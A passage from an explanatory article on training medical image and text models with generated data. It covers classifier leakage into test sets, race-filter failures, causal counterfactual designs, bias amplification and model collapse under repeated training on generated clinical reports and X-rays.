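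The classifiers that checked the images also brought in outside information, some of it from the test collections. The race and age classifiers belong to TorchXRayVision, a public software library. The age classifier appears to be the one that Ieki, Ito and colleagues (2022) describe in *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis*. They trained it on 102,029 NIH images from 28,029 of that collection's 30,805 patients. The sex classifier's filename indicates that it was trained on CheXpert. The library's page doesn't list the race classifier's training data.

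The Stanford team also used a disease classifier from the library to help choose which version of the generator to keep. The tag for a related model, TorchXRayVision's *resnet50-res512-all*, lists NIH, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC among its training data, and the disease classifier was probably trained on the same data. If so, VinDr is the only outside test collection that none of these classifiers is known to have used. It is also the only one on which mixing brought no improvement.

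This may be a coincidence. VinDr is small, comes from a different part of the world and may include X-rays taken from a different direction. The leak was also indirect, since the classifiers only accepted or rejected generated images and never passed on a test patient's image or diagnosis. Still, the age filter may have had more influence than suggested by the 0.2% of requests that never passed it. In a trial of the generator, the estimated ages were typically off by 8.9 years, more than the seven the filter allowed, so many images probably failed at the first attempt. The rise on VinDr after pretraining shows that generated images can help without a known leak. Repeating the experiment with filters trained only on Boston patients would show how much the leak added on the other collections.

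### Forty times more images of the same patients

Of the 58,558 abandoned requests, 58,025 were for Asian patients, a count obtained by subtraction. The filters rejected every attempt for 37% of the requests for Asian patients and for less than 0.2% of the requests for any other group. Nearly all these failures were on race, and they account for the 9.2% of all requests that failed for that reason.

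Moroianu and colleagues suggest two causes: the training set had only 2,452 images of Asian patients, less than 4% of the total, and race has no direct sign on a chest X-ray. Yet *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that classifiers accurately identify patients' self-reported race, often when clinical experts can't. *Hidden Racial Variables*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggests that they may be detecting illnesses common around a particular hospital, or technical differences between images. An image that passed the race filter therefore had whatever features the classifier responds to, which may have little to do with the patient's body.

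An earlier quality test did not reveal the problem. In that test, 98% of generated images matched the requested race, but the requests came from a validation set in which only 14 of 1,295 images showed Asian patients. The generator could have failed on every request for an Asian patient and still scored almost 99%.

The high pass rate for Hispanic patients is not good evidence that the generator handled this group well. All but 58 of about 156,000 requests passed, although there were only 5,521 real images of Hispanic patients. TorchXRayVision's page lists only Asian, Black and White as the race classifier's possible answers, though the page describes an older version of the library than the one the Stanford team used. If the classifier still had no Hispanic answer, no Hispanic image could have matched its request exactly, so the researchers must have applied some other rule or skipped the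 check.

The set contains 40 times as many generated images of Asian patients as real ones. About 2.5% of the training images show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. At that rate, about 60 of the real images of Asian patients would show one, compared with about 2,500 of the generated images. The generator can combine what it learned about collapsed lungs from all 1,696 real examples with what it learned about Asian patients. If a collapsed lung looks the same in every group, the extra images give the classifier useful examples and increase the group's weight in training, much like the reweighting that Ma and colleagues analysed.

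If it looks different in Asian patients, the generator had only about 60 images to learn the difference from. Forty times as many images also can't correct for differences between those Boston patients and Asian patients elsewhere. The real training images included nobody under 18, while the NIH and PadChest tests included about 3,700 images of children. The comparisons between age groups begin at 18, so they don't show how the classifiers did on children.

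### Adding another hospital's information

Khosravi and colleagues' main experiments help separate the effect of more images from the effect of more information. Their generator learned from CheXpert and made up to ten new images for each real one, with the same diagnoses and demographic details. Adding ten synthetic images per real one raised AUROC by 0.022 on new CheXpert patients, 0.021 on MIMIC and 0.017 on X-rays from Emory University. As in Google's X-ray result, the gains at other hospitals were modest and came without using any images from those hospitals.

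They then trained a classifier on real MIMIC images and added the generated CheXpert images. The score on real CheXpert patients rose from 0.758 to 0.793 with one generated image for each original, and to 0.801 with ten. Most of the gain came with the first set of generated images, which gave the classifier its first information about Stanford's patients. On patients from Emory, whose images were in neither dataset, the score rose only from 0.784 to 0.791.

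Real data from a different source made a larger difference at Emory. A classifier trained on real MIMIC images alone scored 0.784 there, while one trained on CheXpert with ten generated images per original scored 0.756. The MIMIC set was more than twice as large as the real CheXpert set, and its diagnoses co-occurred in patterns closer to Emory's. Khosravi and colleagues conclude that gathering more real data should be the first choice for enlarging a dataset.

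They also found that a test can overstate the improvement if it uses images the generator was trained on. When they added the CheXpert images to MIMIC, the score rose by 0.070 on CheXpert images from the generator's training data, but by only 0.043 on new patients from the same hospital. In the Stanford study, the generator was not trained on images from the Boston test patients.

### Training images from a general-purpose generator

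Developers without hospital records can now create X-rays with a commercial image generator. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana to generate 300 chest X-rays, half showing pneumonia and half showing healthy lungs. They trained a classifier on 220 of the images, used 30 for validation and 50 for testing, and then tested the classifier on two public collections of real X-rays. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with 300 real CheXpert images.

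| Test images | AUROC, trained on Nano Banana images | AUROC, trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 generated X-rays | 0.994 | not reported |
| RSNA collection, 14,863 real X-rays | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Chest X-Ray collection, 5,856 real X-rays | 0.792 | 0.845 |

The near-perfect score on generated images did not predict the scores on real ones well. On the real X-rays, the differences in score between the two kinds of training data were not statistically significant, but Peng and colleagues did not design the study to show that the two are equally good. A classifier trained on 300 RoentGen-v2 images did about as well as the one trained on Nano Banana images on the Chest X-Ray collection, and better on the RSNA collection.

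Nano Banana's images carried a watermark and often showed too much of the body, so the researchers cropped the bottom 30% of each image. Without cropping, the score on the Chest X-Ray collection was only 0.643.

The generated X-rays showed adults, whereas the Chest X-Ray collection includes children. This mismatch may be one reason scores were lower there than on the RSNA images. The RSNA test was also easier, because Peng and colleagues left out X-rays that were abnormal but had no lung opacity. The mismatch probably doesn't explain why models trained on real images scored higher than those trained on generated ones, since the CheXpert patients seem to have been adults too.

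Nano Banana's own training data may also have included public medical images, so we don't know how much these tests differed from that data. A classifier trained on retinal photographs generated by Nano Banana scored 0.963 for detecting retinal detachment in a public collection but 0.663 in a private one. The private cases were probably harder, because VisionFM, a specialist eye model that the researchers fine-tuned on real photographs, also fell from 0.937 to 0.628 on the same two collections. But if a generator was trained on a test collection, a good score on that collection is weak evidence that the classifier will work well at a new hospital.

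Peng and colleagues also used Nano Banana to fill gaps in a real dataset of neck-artery ultrasounds. They added 240 generated images for two under-represented age groups to 7,132 real training images. The AUROC for recognising each group rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but the error ranges overlapped. When they instead replaced 240 real images with generated ones, the average score hardly changed.

In another test, Peng and colleagues added 100 generated images of people with a body mass index (BMI) between 17 and 25 to help a model estimate BMI from an ultrasound. The average error fell from 1.85 to 1.80. But when an expert tried to pick the person with the higher BMI in 50 pairs of generated images, the expert was right on 18 pairs, wrong on 16 and undecided on 16. Peng and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the improvement came from real signs of body mass or from something else in the images.

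With uncropped versions of the generated images, the average error stayed at 1.85, but the error fell from 1.91 to 1.75 for people with a BMI of 25 or below and rose from 1.79 to 1.96 for people with a higher BMI.

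## Which correlations an image generator copies

When the Stanford team turned a report about a White man into a request for an X-ray of a Black woman, they left the finding unchanged. They could have changed it too, because the variables that describe real patients are correlated. Older patients, for example, more often have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A developer who changes one variable therefore has to decide which others should change with it. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways of deciding, first on coloured digits and then on chest X-rays.

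### One patient, three designs

Suppose a developer has an X-ray of a healthy 45-year-old woman and wants a version with an effusion. The generator uses the original image and three variables: her age $a$, her lung volume $l$, and $e$, which is 1 if she has an effusion and 0 if she doesn't. The developer sets $e$ to 1. A tilde marks the values used for the new image.

The deterministic design keeps everything else fixed:

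$$\tilde e = 1,\quad \tilde a = a,\quad \tilde l = l.$$

The woman is still 45, but her lungs are also still the same size, even though an effusion should have compressed them. Ibrahim and colleagues classify Google's method, which sampled evenly across groups, as deterministic.

The undirected design lets every associated variable follow:

$$\tilde e = 1,\quad (\tilde a, \tilde l) \sim p(a, l \mid e = 1).$$

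Here $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $p(a, l \mid e = 1)$ is the distribution of age and lung volume among source patients with an effusion. In CheXpert, the Stanford collection, patients with an effusion are 63.1 years old on average, and those without one are 58.7. The woman's lungs will probably shrink, as they should, but she will probably also get older, even though an effusion doesn't affect age.

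The causal design needs a graph, a diagram in which people have drawn an arrow from each cause to its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues drew arrows from age to effusion, from age to lung volume and from effusion to lung volume. Only variables downstream of the change can then follow:

$$\tilde e = 1,\quad \tilde a = a,\quad \tilde l = f(a, 1, u).$$

The function $f$ is a learned rule that computes lung volume from age, effusion and $u$, which stands for everything else that affects this woman's lungs. The model estimates $u$ from her original values, sets $e$ to 1, and computes her lung volume again. Her age stays at 45, and the new volume is smaller. The paper's title refers to the notation $do(e=1)$, which means setting a variable from outside rather than selecting patients who already have that value.

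All three designs can also make X-rays of new patients from scratch. If the developer asks for an effusion, the undirected design draws an age from patients with effusions, while the other two draw it from all patients.

### Digits with known rules

Nobody knows the true rules that link age, disease and lung volume, so Ibrahim and colleagues began with handwritten digits that they coloured by their own rules. They wrote four sets of rules, each with its own graph, and trained a generator of each design on each set. They then changed one variable at a time and measured how probable the resulting images were under the true rules, as a log-likelihood (higher is better).

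In one set, the digit influenced both the foreground and the background colour. Changing the digit should therefore have changed the foreground. On this test, the causal and undirected generators scored −1.51 and −1.52, and the deterministic one scored −2.56. Changing the foreground should have left the background the same. On this second test, the causal and deterministic generators scored −1.14 and −1.15, and the undirected one, which sometimes altered the digit too, scored −2.12. Across all four sets, the causal generator was either the best or not significantly worse than the best.

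They then reversed the arrows in one of the graphs without changing the data. On every change, the causal generator now did about as badly as whichever of the other two did worse. With the arrows reversed, changing a cause no longer changes its effects, which is the deterministic design's mistake, and changing an effect changes its cause, which is the undirected design's mistake.

### X-rays with a planted bias

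On CheXpert, adding or removing an effusion changed the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years in the undirected design, 3.5 in the deterministic design and 3.8 in the causal one. The two smaller figures are close to the method's error, since apparent age was off by about 3 years even when the researchers set the age themselves.

A variable held fixed in the description sometimes changed in the image. A change in lung volume shouldn't add or remove an effusion, but it did in 56% of the undirected images and in just over 30% of the others. The part of the generator that draws the image had presumably learned to associate small lungs with fluid, though the classifier that checked the images may have learned the same association.

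Ibrahim and colleagues planted a false link between sex and effusion to test whether the designs could repair a biased dataset. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men in the training data were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They trained the generators on these data and made one synthetic image per real image with the proportions reversed, so that sex no longer predicted effusion in the combined set of real and synthetic images. They trained a classifier on the combined set and tested it on CheXpert patients without the planted link. They repeated this at several bias levels, with 1% to 100% of the labels available. In a separate test, they trained with 10% of the labels and used MIMIC, the Boston collection, as the second hospital.

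| Images added to the real ones | CheXpert AUROC, average of 21 settings | MIMIC AUROC | MIMIC gap between best and worst age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.789 | 0.873 | 0.087 |
| New patients, deterministic | 0.807 | 0.892 | 0.055 |
| New patients, undirected | 0.822 | 0.890 | 0.070 |
| New patients, causal | 0.823 | 0.892 | 0.052 |
| Edited real images, deterministic | 0.798 | 0.891 | 0.062 |
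| Edited real images, undirected | 0.815 | 0.894 | 0.077 |
| Edited real images, causal | 0.817 | 0.897 | 0.067 |

All six kinds of synthetic data helped on average, but the direction of the arrows hardly affected AUROC. On CheXpert, the causal design beat the undirected one by at most 0.002. This is expected because the researchers set sex and effusion themselves in every design. The designs differed only in how they handled age and lung volume, which were not part of the planted bias.

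The graph helped when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, AUROC averaged 0.754 without synthetic images. Adding synthetic images of new patients raised it to 0.791 with the deterministic design, 0.806 with the undirected and 0.810 with the causal. Ibrahim and colleagues think that age and lung volume compensated for the missing labels. The generators could also learn from images with missing labels, which may explain part of the gain, as in Google's tissue experiment. With all labels available and the most extreme bias excluded, synthetic images raised the average only from 0.862 to between 0.864 and 0.875. In a few settings they lowered the score.

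At the most extreme bias level, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The classifier scored 0.503 without synthetic images, about chance, and at most 0.527 with the causal design. A generator trained without any X-rays of men with effusions can't learn to distinguish signs of fluid from signs of sex in the women's X-rays.

The age gap on MIMIC is the clearest evidence against the undirected design. Ibrahim and colleagues hadn't tried to balance age, but the gap was smaller in all three designs than with no synthetic data, and it shrank least in the undirected one. That design produced mostly younger patients when asked for healthy ones and mostly older patients when asked for effusions. The classifier therefore saw even more examples of the link between age and effusion that was already in the real data. They describe this as exacerbating a bias. The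 generated data did exaggerate the link, but the classifier's age gap still shrank. The causal design had no clear advantage over the deterministic one here, since its gap was slightly smaller for new patients and slightly larger for edited images.

### From copying to exaggeration

A generator can do harm even when it copies a proportion exactly. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 40 women with a rare condition, and 26 of them happened to be imaged on a portable scanner, although the true share is half. With only 40 patients, that difference could be chance, and a cautious analyst would conclude little from it. A generator that has learned the 65% share and makes 4,000 images will produce about 2,600 with the marks of a portable scanner. An excess that large could not be chance among 4,000 separate patients, and a classifier trained on the images cannot detect that they come from only 40.

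How the model chooses its outputs partly determines whether the share also rises. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. A model that labels new photographs at random in those proportions keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds, while one that always picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse. They also prove a limit on bias for models retrained on their own labels. If each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, and each round adds $m$ labels from people and $k$ from the model, the bias never moves more than $\frac{m+k}{m}\delta$ from where it started. Their theory covers labels rather than generated images.

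In diffusion models, the guidance setting can have a similar effect to always choosing the likeliest label. Guidance aims at the distribution

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\omega},$$

where $x$ is a partly finished image, $c$ is the request and $\omega$ is the strength of the guidance. At $\omega = 1$ the generator aims to copy the source. Suppose the unfinished image already shows roughly how old the patient is, but not yet whether there is fluid. Suppose also that old and young patients are equally common, and that 40% of the old and 20% of the young have effusions. A request for an effusion at $\omega = 1$ favours old patients by 2 to 1, so about 67% of the images show an old patient. At $\omega = 4$ the odds become $2^4$, or 16 to 1, and the share rises to 94%. Real generators follow the formula only approximately.

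In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) planted correlations in images of coloured digits and faces, and found that the same trained model could weaken or strengthen them depending on its settings. Low guidance with few denoising steps weakened the correlations, and high guidance strengthened them. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps, and it kept rising after image quality had stopped improving. The depth of the network may matter too. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a small model trained on 90% sixes and 10% nines produced roughly those proportions, while deeper models produced too many sixes.

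Knowing the causal graph doesn't prevent this kind of exaggeration. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, changed the sex of patients in MIMIC X-rays and measured how well a classifier recognised the attributes that should have stayed the same. Ordinary guidance raised the classifier's AUROC on those attributes by 10.7 points, because it strengthened everything in the description, not just sex. Guiding the changed and unchanged attributes separately cut the rise to 0.6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of designs doesn't cover this problem because they used a different kind of generator, a variational autoencoder.

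Such side effects also matter when researchers use edited images to examine a classifier. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, report that their edited X-rays can be used to reveal and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. But if an edit meant to change only sex also makes the disease more visible, a change in the classifier's diagnosis doesn't show that it was relying on sex.

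A classifier can add bias even if the generator copies perfectly. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) count bias as amplified when the difference in error between two groups is larger with one model trained on both than with a separate model for each. In their simplified linear models, this can happen even when the groups are the same size and there is no misleading correlation, especially if the model has more parameters than training examples. Balancing the requests to a generator therefore doesn't guarantee equal results across groups.

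Ibrahim and colleagues cite this theory to support the concern that synthetic data can amplify bias, although it concerns predictors rather than generators. They also cite *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), which studies bias that grows over successive models. Their experimental evidence comes from *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024), but its results were mixed. Chen and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in a collection of 2.8 million with versions generated by Stable Diffusion, and found that some measures of bias rose and others fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated images may have repeated biases already in the collection, or that blurry faces left the new models less to learn about people's appearance.

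### Where the graph comes from

The causal design's advantage comes from the arrows, which people have to supply. Ibrahim and colleagues offer some clinical evidence that age causes effusions, but say they simply assume it for the experiment. The arrow from age to lung volume is open to dispute. According to *Molecular and physiological manifestations and measurement of aging in humans*, average total lung capacity doesn't change significantly with age, but *The aging lung* describes it as lower in elderly people.

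Their graph also has no arrow from sex to lung volume, although *Sex matters* reports that men's lungs are about 10% to 12% larger than women's. If a developer used this graph to change an image of a woman into one of a man, the causal design would keep her lung volume. Thousands of such images would add men with lungs that are too small to the classifier's training data, an error that wasn't in the real data.

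Other researchers have made different choices for similar X-rays. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) also assumes that age causes effusions, but Xia and colleagues leave age out and treat sex, race and effusion as independent. Such differences are hard to settle from the data. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) says it is fundamentally challenging to recover a full graph from observations alone, because they don't show what happens when somebody changes a variable. Ibrahim and colleagues advise that developers unsure of the graph may do better with one of the other two designs.

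Even with a correct graph, the generator learns the strength of each link from the source data. Suppose the graph correctly shows that age affects the risk of an effusion at Hospitals A and B, but Hospital B treats many young adults whose effusions come from tuberculosis. A generator trained on Hospital A's data would learn the wrong effusion rates by age for Hospital B.

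## Repeated training on generated medical records and images

When a generator exaggerates a correlation, training another generator on its output can spread the error. Hospitals could unintentionally start such a chain, because doctors now use language models to draft reports and discharge notes, which go into the records that developers later use as training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this chain with clinical notes, X-ray reports and chest X-rays. Within four rounds, the models had lost much of the medical content of the real data, and a test on generated text would have missed the loss.

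### Each model learns from the last

He and colleagues trained the first model, generation 0, on real data. They trained generation 1 only on data that generation 0 generated, then generation 2 on generation 1's output, and so on up to generation 4. Every language model started from the same pretrained weights, not from its predecessor's, so damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

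They repeated this with several kinds of record. GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Qwen3 and Llama 2 are larger models from Alibaba and Meta.

| Task | Model | Real data at the start | Change by generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write radiology reports | GPT-2 | 216,307 reports | Different words used: 12,078 to about 200 |
| Write general clinical notes | GPT-2 | 790 notes | Different medical terms: 656 to 222 |
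| Write glaucoma notes | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 notes | Diagnostic terms: down 78.5% |
| Write discharge instructions | GPT-2 medium | 9,464 summaries | Practical instructions per 1,000 words: 7.89 to 1.18 |
| Report on a given X-ray | R2GenGPT, built on Llama 2 | 9,781 X-rays and reports | Share of reports that were unique: 96.2% to 0.9% |
| Generate X-rays | Small diffusion model | 5,534 X-rays | Share of men: 53% to 70% |

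### What disappeared

The generation 4 radiology reports that He and colleagues sampled contained no mention of masses, nodules or fractures. They mostly contained common diagnoses such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

The glaucoma notes got worse in a different way, which a developer who judged them by vocabulary size would have mistaken for improvement. The number of distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 because the models added irrelevant text, while the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became rare.

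In the X-ray reporting experiment, only the reports were generated. Every generation was trained on the same real images, yet detection of consolidation, oedema and cardiomegaly fell from more than 80% of cases in generation 0 to fewer than 10% in generation 4. (The article gives contradictory figures for pneumothorax and for pleural effusion.) The real images couldn't correct the reports because training teaches the model to reproduce whatever report comes with an image. If one model overlooks the fluid in an X-ray, the next learns to write a normal report for similar X-rays.

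False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" on an X-ray that shows a critical finding, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. These are probably percentages of all reports, including those on healthy patients, since by then the model was missing most critical findings. The share of reports with invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the additional errors were mainly omissions.

The generated X-rays also became steadily less like the real ones. He and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a standard image network extracts from two sets of images and is higher when the sets differ more. The distance rose from 22.9 in generation 1 to 115.9 in generation 4. Consolidation and pneumonia became less common, and the apparent ages narrowed towards about 60. The share of men also changed, but this is harder to interpret because estimates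 of sex from an X-ray may become less reliable as the images lose detail.

He and colleagues also trained diagnostic classifiers on generated X-rays and tested them on 500 real ones. Classifiers trained on 5,000 generated images mostly did worse than those trained on 5,000 real images, with AUROC lower by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones slightly improved detection of some conditions but worsened detection of others.

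Other studies have usually found a benefit from adding generated images to real ones. Folguera-Profitós (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies and found a median gain of 4.0% in the area under the curve, though only 38% of the studies had a low risk of bias. He and colleagues' generator was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on 5,534 small X-rays, whereas RoentGen-v2, whose images did improve classifiers, built on a pretrained model and radiologists' descriptions. He and colleagues' generator also couldn't generate images of a chosen disease, so another classifier probably labeled its images, and that classifier's mistakes would have carried over into the labels. With 500 test images, a condition present in 5% of patients would supply only 25 cases, too few to reveal a small gain.

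### Easy to predict and wrong

He and colleagues' most useful result for anyone designing a test concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the perplexity over $N$ tokens is

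$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%, while a perplexity of 200 means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

In an experiment with 5,000 radiology reports per round, perplexity on real reports rose about 39-fold, from about 5.4 at generation 0 to 211.5 at generation 4. On its own text, generation 4 had a perplexity of 1.08. It typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93% on its own text and 0.5% on real reports. A developer who tested generation 4 only on generated reports would have concluded that it was nearly perfect and missed the decline. An AI judge could similarly miss a fault that it shares with the model it grades.

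The 1.08 is less striking than it looks, because a model can nearly always predict its own text easily, especially when the developers set it to favour likely words, as He and colleagues did. Even models that trained on 75% real reports in every round had a perplexity of only 1.54 on their own text. Most of the gap comes from the perplexity on real reports, which varied widely (standard deviation 209).

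Perplexity also measures certainty about the next token, not certainty about a diagnosis. He and colleagues write that "false diagnostic confidence" masks the decline, but that phrase combines the perplexity result with the false reassurance result, which came from a different model. The X-ray experiment shows directly that reports omitted serious findings, but it did not measure the model's confidence.

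Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until each was clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had written it. They had to change 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% after one round of training on generated ones, and an average of 87.6% over the next two rounds. Quality clearly declined, but the first model was already poor, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast a good one would deteriorate.

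### Three attempted remedies

He and colleagues tried generating more data, mixing in real data, and filtering the mixture. The table gives the results for radiology reports at generation 4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on own text | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 generated reports | 1.08 | 211.5 |
| 10,000 generated reports, rising to 25,000 | 1.09 | 346.6 |
| 25% real, 75% generated | 1.49 | 8.19 |
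| 25% real, 75% generated, with filtering | 1.59 | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 1.48 | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 1.54 | 6.21 |

More generated data made the models worse at predicting real reports. Using five times as many generated X-rays improved image quality by only about 10%, and the share of men still rose to 74%.

Real data helped, and more of it helped more, but going from none to 25% had by far the largest effect. (Elsewhere, the article reports wider gaps between the two perplexities, but the shares of real data rank in the same order.) The models could predict real reports but still did not write like radiologists. With 25% real data, the generated reports contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data. A model can give rare words a reasonable probability and still almost never write them if the software that picks its words favours the most likely ones.

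The filter kept the 75% of generated reports that most resembled real ones, as measured by a separate language model. It favoured the most unusual half of the real reports, to preserve rare cases. Filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, still a tiny fraction of the original, and hardly changed the perplexity on real reports.

At the same 25% share of real images, filtering improved the quality of the generated X-rays by 40%, to nearly that of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real images. The ages of the apparent patients were harder to correct. He and colleagues found that the age distribution differed from that of the real patients by 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 with 25%, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. The large error even with 75% real images suggests that much of it comes from a single round of generation, or from estimating age from the images, rather than from repeated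 training.

### Why rare cases go first

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the term widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, and that the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution disappear.

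Chance alone can produce this. Suppose that one report in 1,000 mentions a rare tumour, and that each model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly and writes 1,000 reports to train the next. The chance that the first set doesn't mention the tumour is 37%, and if it doesn't, later models can't learn about it. After four rounds, the chance that the tumour has disappeared from the reports is about 69%.

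But chance can't explain the losses in He and colleagues' largest experiment. Among 216,307 reports, a finding that occurs in one in 1,000 would appear about 216 times in each round, far too often to disappear by chance within four rounds. Something must have systematically made rare findings less frequent, and one likely cause is how the models selected words.

In the remedy experiments, He and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words, and at 1 the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of one word against another to the power $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. Suppose a model must choose between "no" and "small" before "effusion", and real reports have "small" 10% of the time. The odds against "small" rise from 9 to 1 to 23 to 1, so the word appears in about 4% of the generated reports.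 The next model is trained on the 4% as if it were the true rate and reduces it again. After four rounds, the share is about 0.01%. The models could also choose only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which excluded all rarer ones. The X-ray reporting model used a method called beam search, which looks for a highly probable report and so tends to favour standard wording.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, give some direct evidence for this. When they trained a series of small language models on each other's stories, error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1, but it rose at both, so word choice is only part of the explanation. Hospital software may well use similar settings. If so, the effect would also matter outside the laboratory.

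### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' main point is that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In one version of their experiment, each model's stories replaced all earlier training data, as in He and colleagues' basic design. In the other, the new stories joined the original ones and everything generated since. Error rose from round to round with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they were the fixed original that later models had to match.)

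They explain the difference with linear regression, where it is possible to calculate the error exactly. Each model learns from labels written by earlier models, with some random noise added. Let $E_1$ be the average error of the first model, trained on real data. With the same amount of data generated in every round, the error of the $n$th model is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1.$$

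With replacement, each model's error contains all the earlier noise plus its own. With accumulation, the data from round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the training set when it is added, so its noise contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The fifth model (generation 4) has 5 times the original error with replacement and 1.46 times with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow. If developers generate more data in each round but discard the real data, the error grows more slowly but still without limit, which fits He and colleagues' failure to prevent collapse with larger generated datasets.

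*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this reply, since it reports that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in the literature. Under one, a model has collapsed if generated data increases its error at all. Under another, it has collapsed only if the error grows without limit over successive rounds. A series that levels off at 1.64 times its original error has collapsed under the first definition but not the second.

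Both definitions use average error, which reflects little about rare cases. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error, and the models still produced both men and women but stopped producing glasses and accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, expect this pattern more widely. They think average error won't grow uncontrollably, but models will lose some of the rare cases in real data. In medicine, a model could score well overall and still miss fractures.

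Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that models can stay close to the truth even as real data becomes a vanishing share of the training data, provided that each round has enough examples and the models meet certain smoothness conditions. They also constructed models that learn well from real data but can fail as early as the second round, even with all the original data still in the training set. These examples are artificial, and they believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

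More recent work asks what happens when new real data keeps arriving. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a simple model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from everything accumulated so far, without knowing which examples are real. Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch added in round $t$, and $b_t$ the batch's share of all the data once it has arrived. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

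$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,b_t = \infty.$$

Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough for the estimates to converge, because with batches of equal size $b_t$ shrinks roughly like $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ grows without bound. But convergence can take a very long time. Once more than half of each batch is generated, the mean converges more slowly than with real data alone, and it slows further as the generated share grows.

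This result depends on keeping data from earlier rounds as well as adding fresh data. In each round, the mixed training sets used by He and colleagues contained new real reports but only the latest model's output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a series of diffusion models trained on similar mixtures drifts away from the real distribution even with a fixed share of fresh data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a stable series when 90% of each round's data was fresh. A hospital that can't keep its old records would therefore need much more new real data than Turgeman and Tirer's theorem might suggest.

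Hospitals generally keep their old records, and doctors correct at least some of the drafts, so He and colleagues' basic loop is an extreme case. They acknowledge that contamination in practice may be more gradual. The article *Clinical Model Autophagy* warns of the same loop in electronic records, but presents it as a theoretical risk. Most of the models in the experiments were also small or several years old. Newer and larger ones may decline more slowly, but *Strong Model Collapse* finds that larger models generally degrade more when the generated data differs significantly from the real data.

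An archive of real records can also preserve only the diseases and patients it contains. If a new disease appears after language models have begun to draft most notes, the older records will contain no cases of it, and what later models learn about it will depend on how accurately doctors correct the drafts. The real reports in He and colleagues' mixtures all came from one Boston hospital, so they could keep later models' output close only to reports on that hospital's patients.

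## Generated medical images and overstated test results

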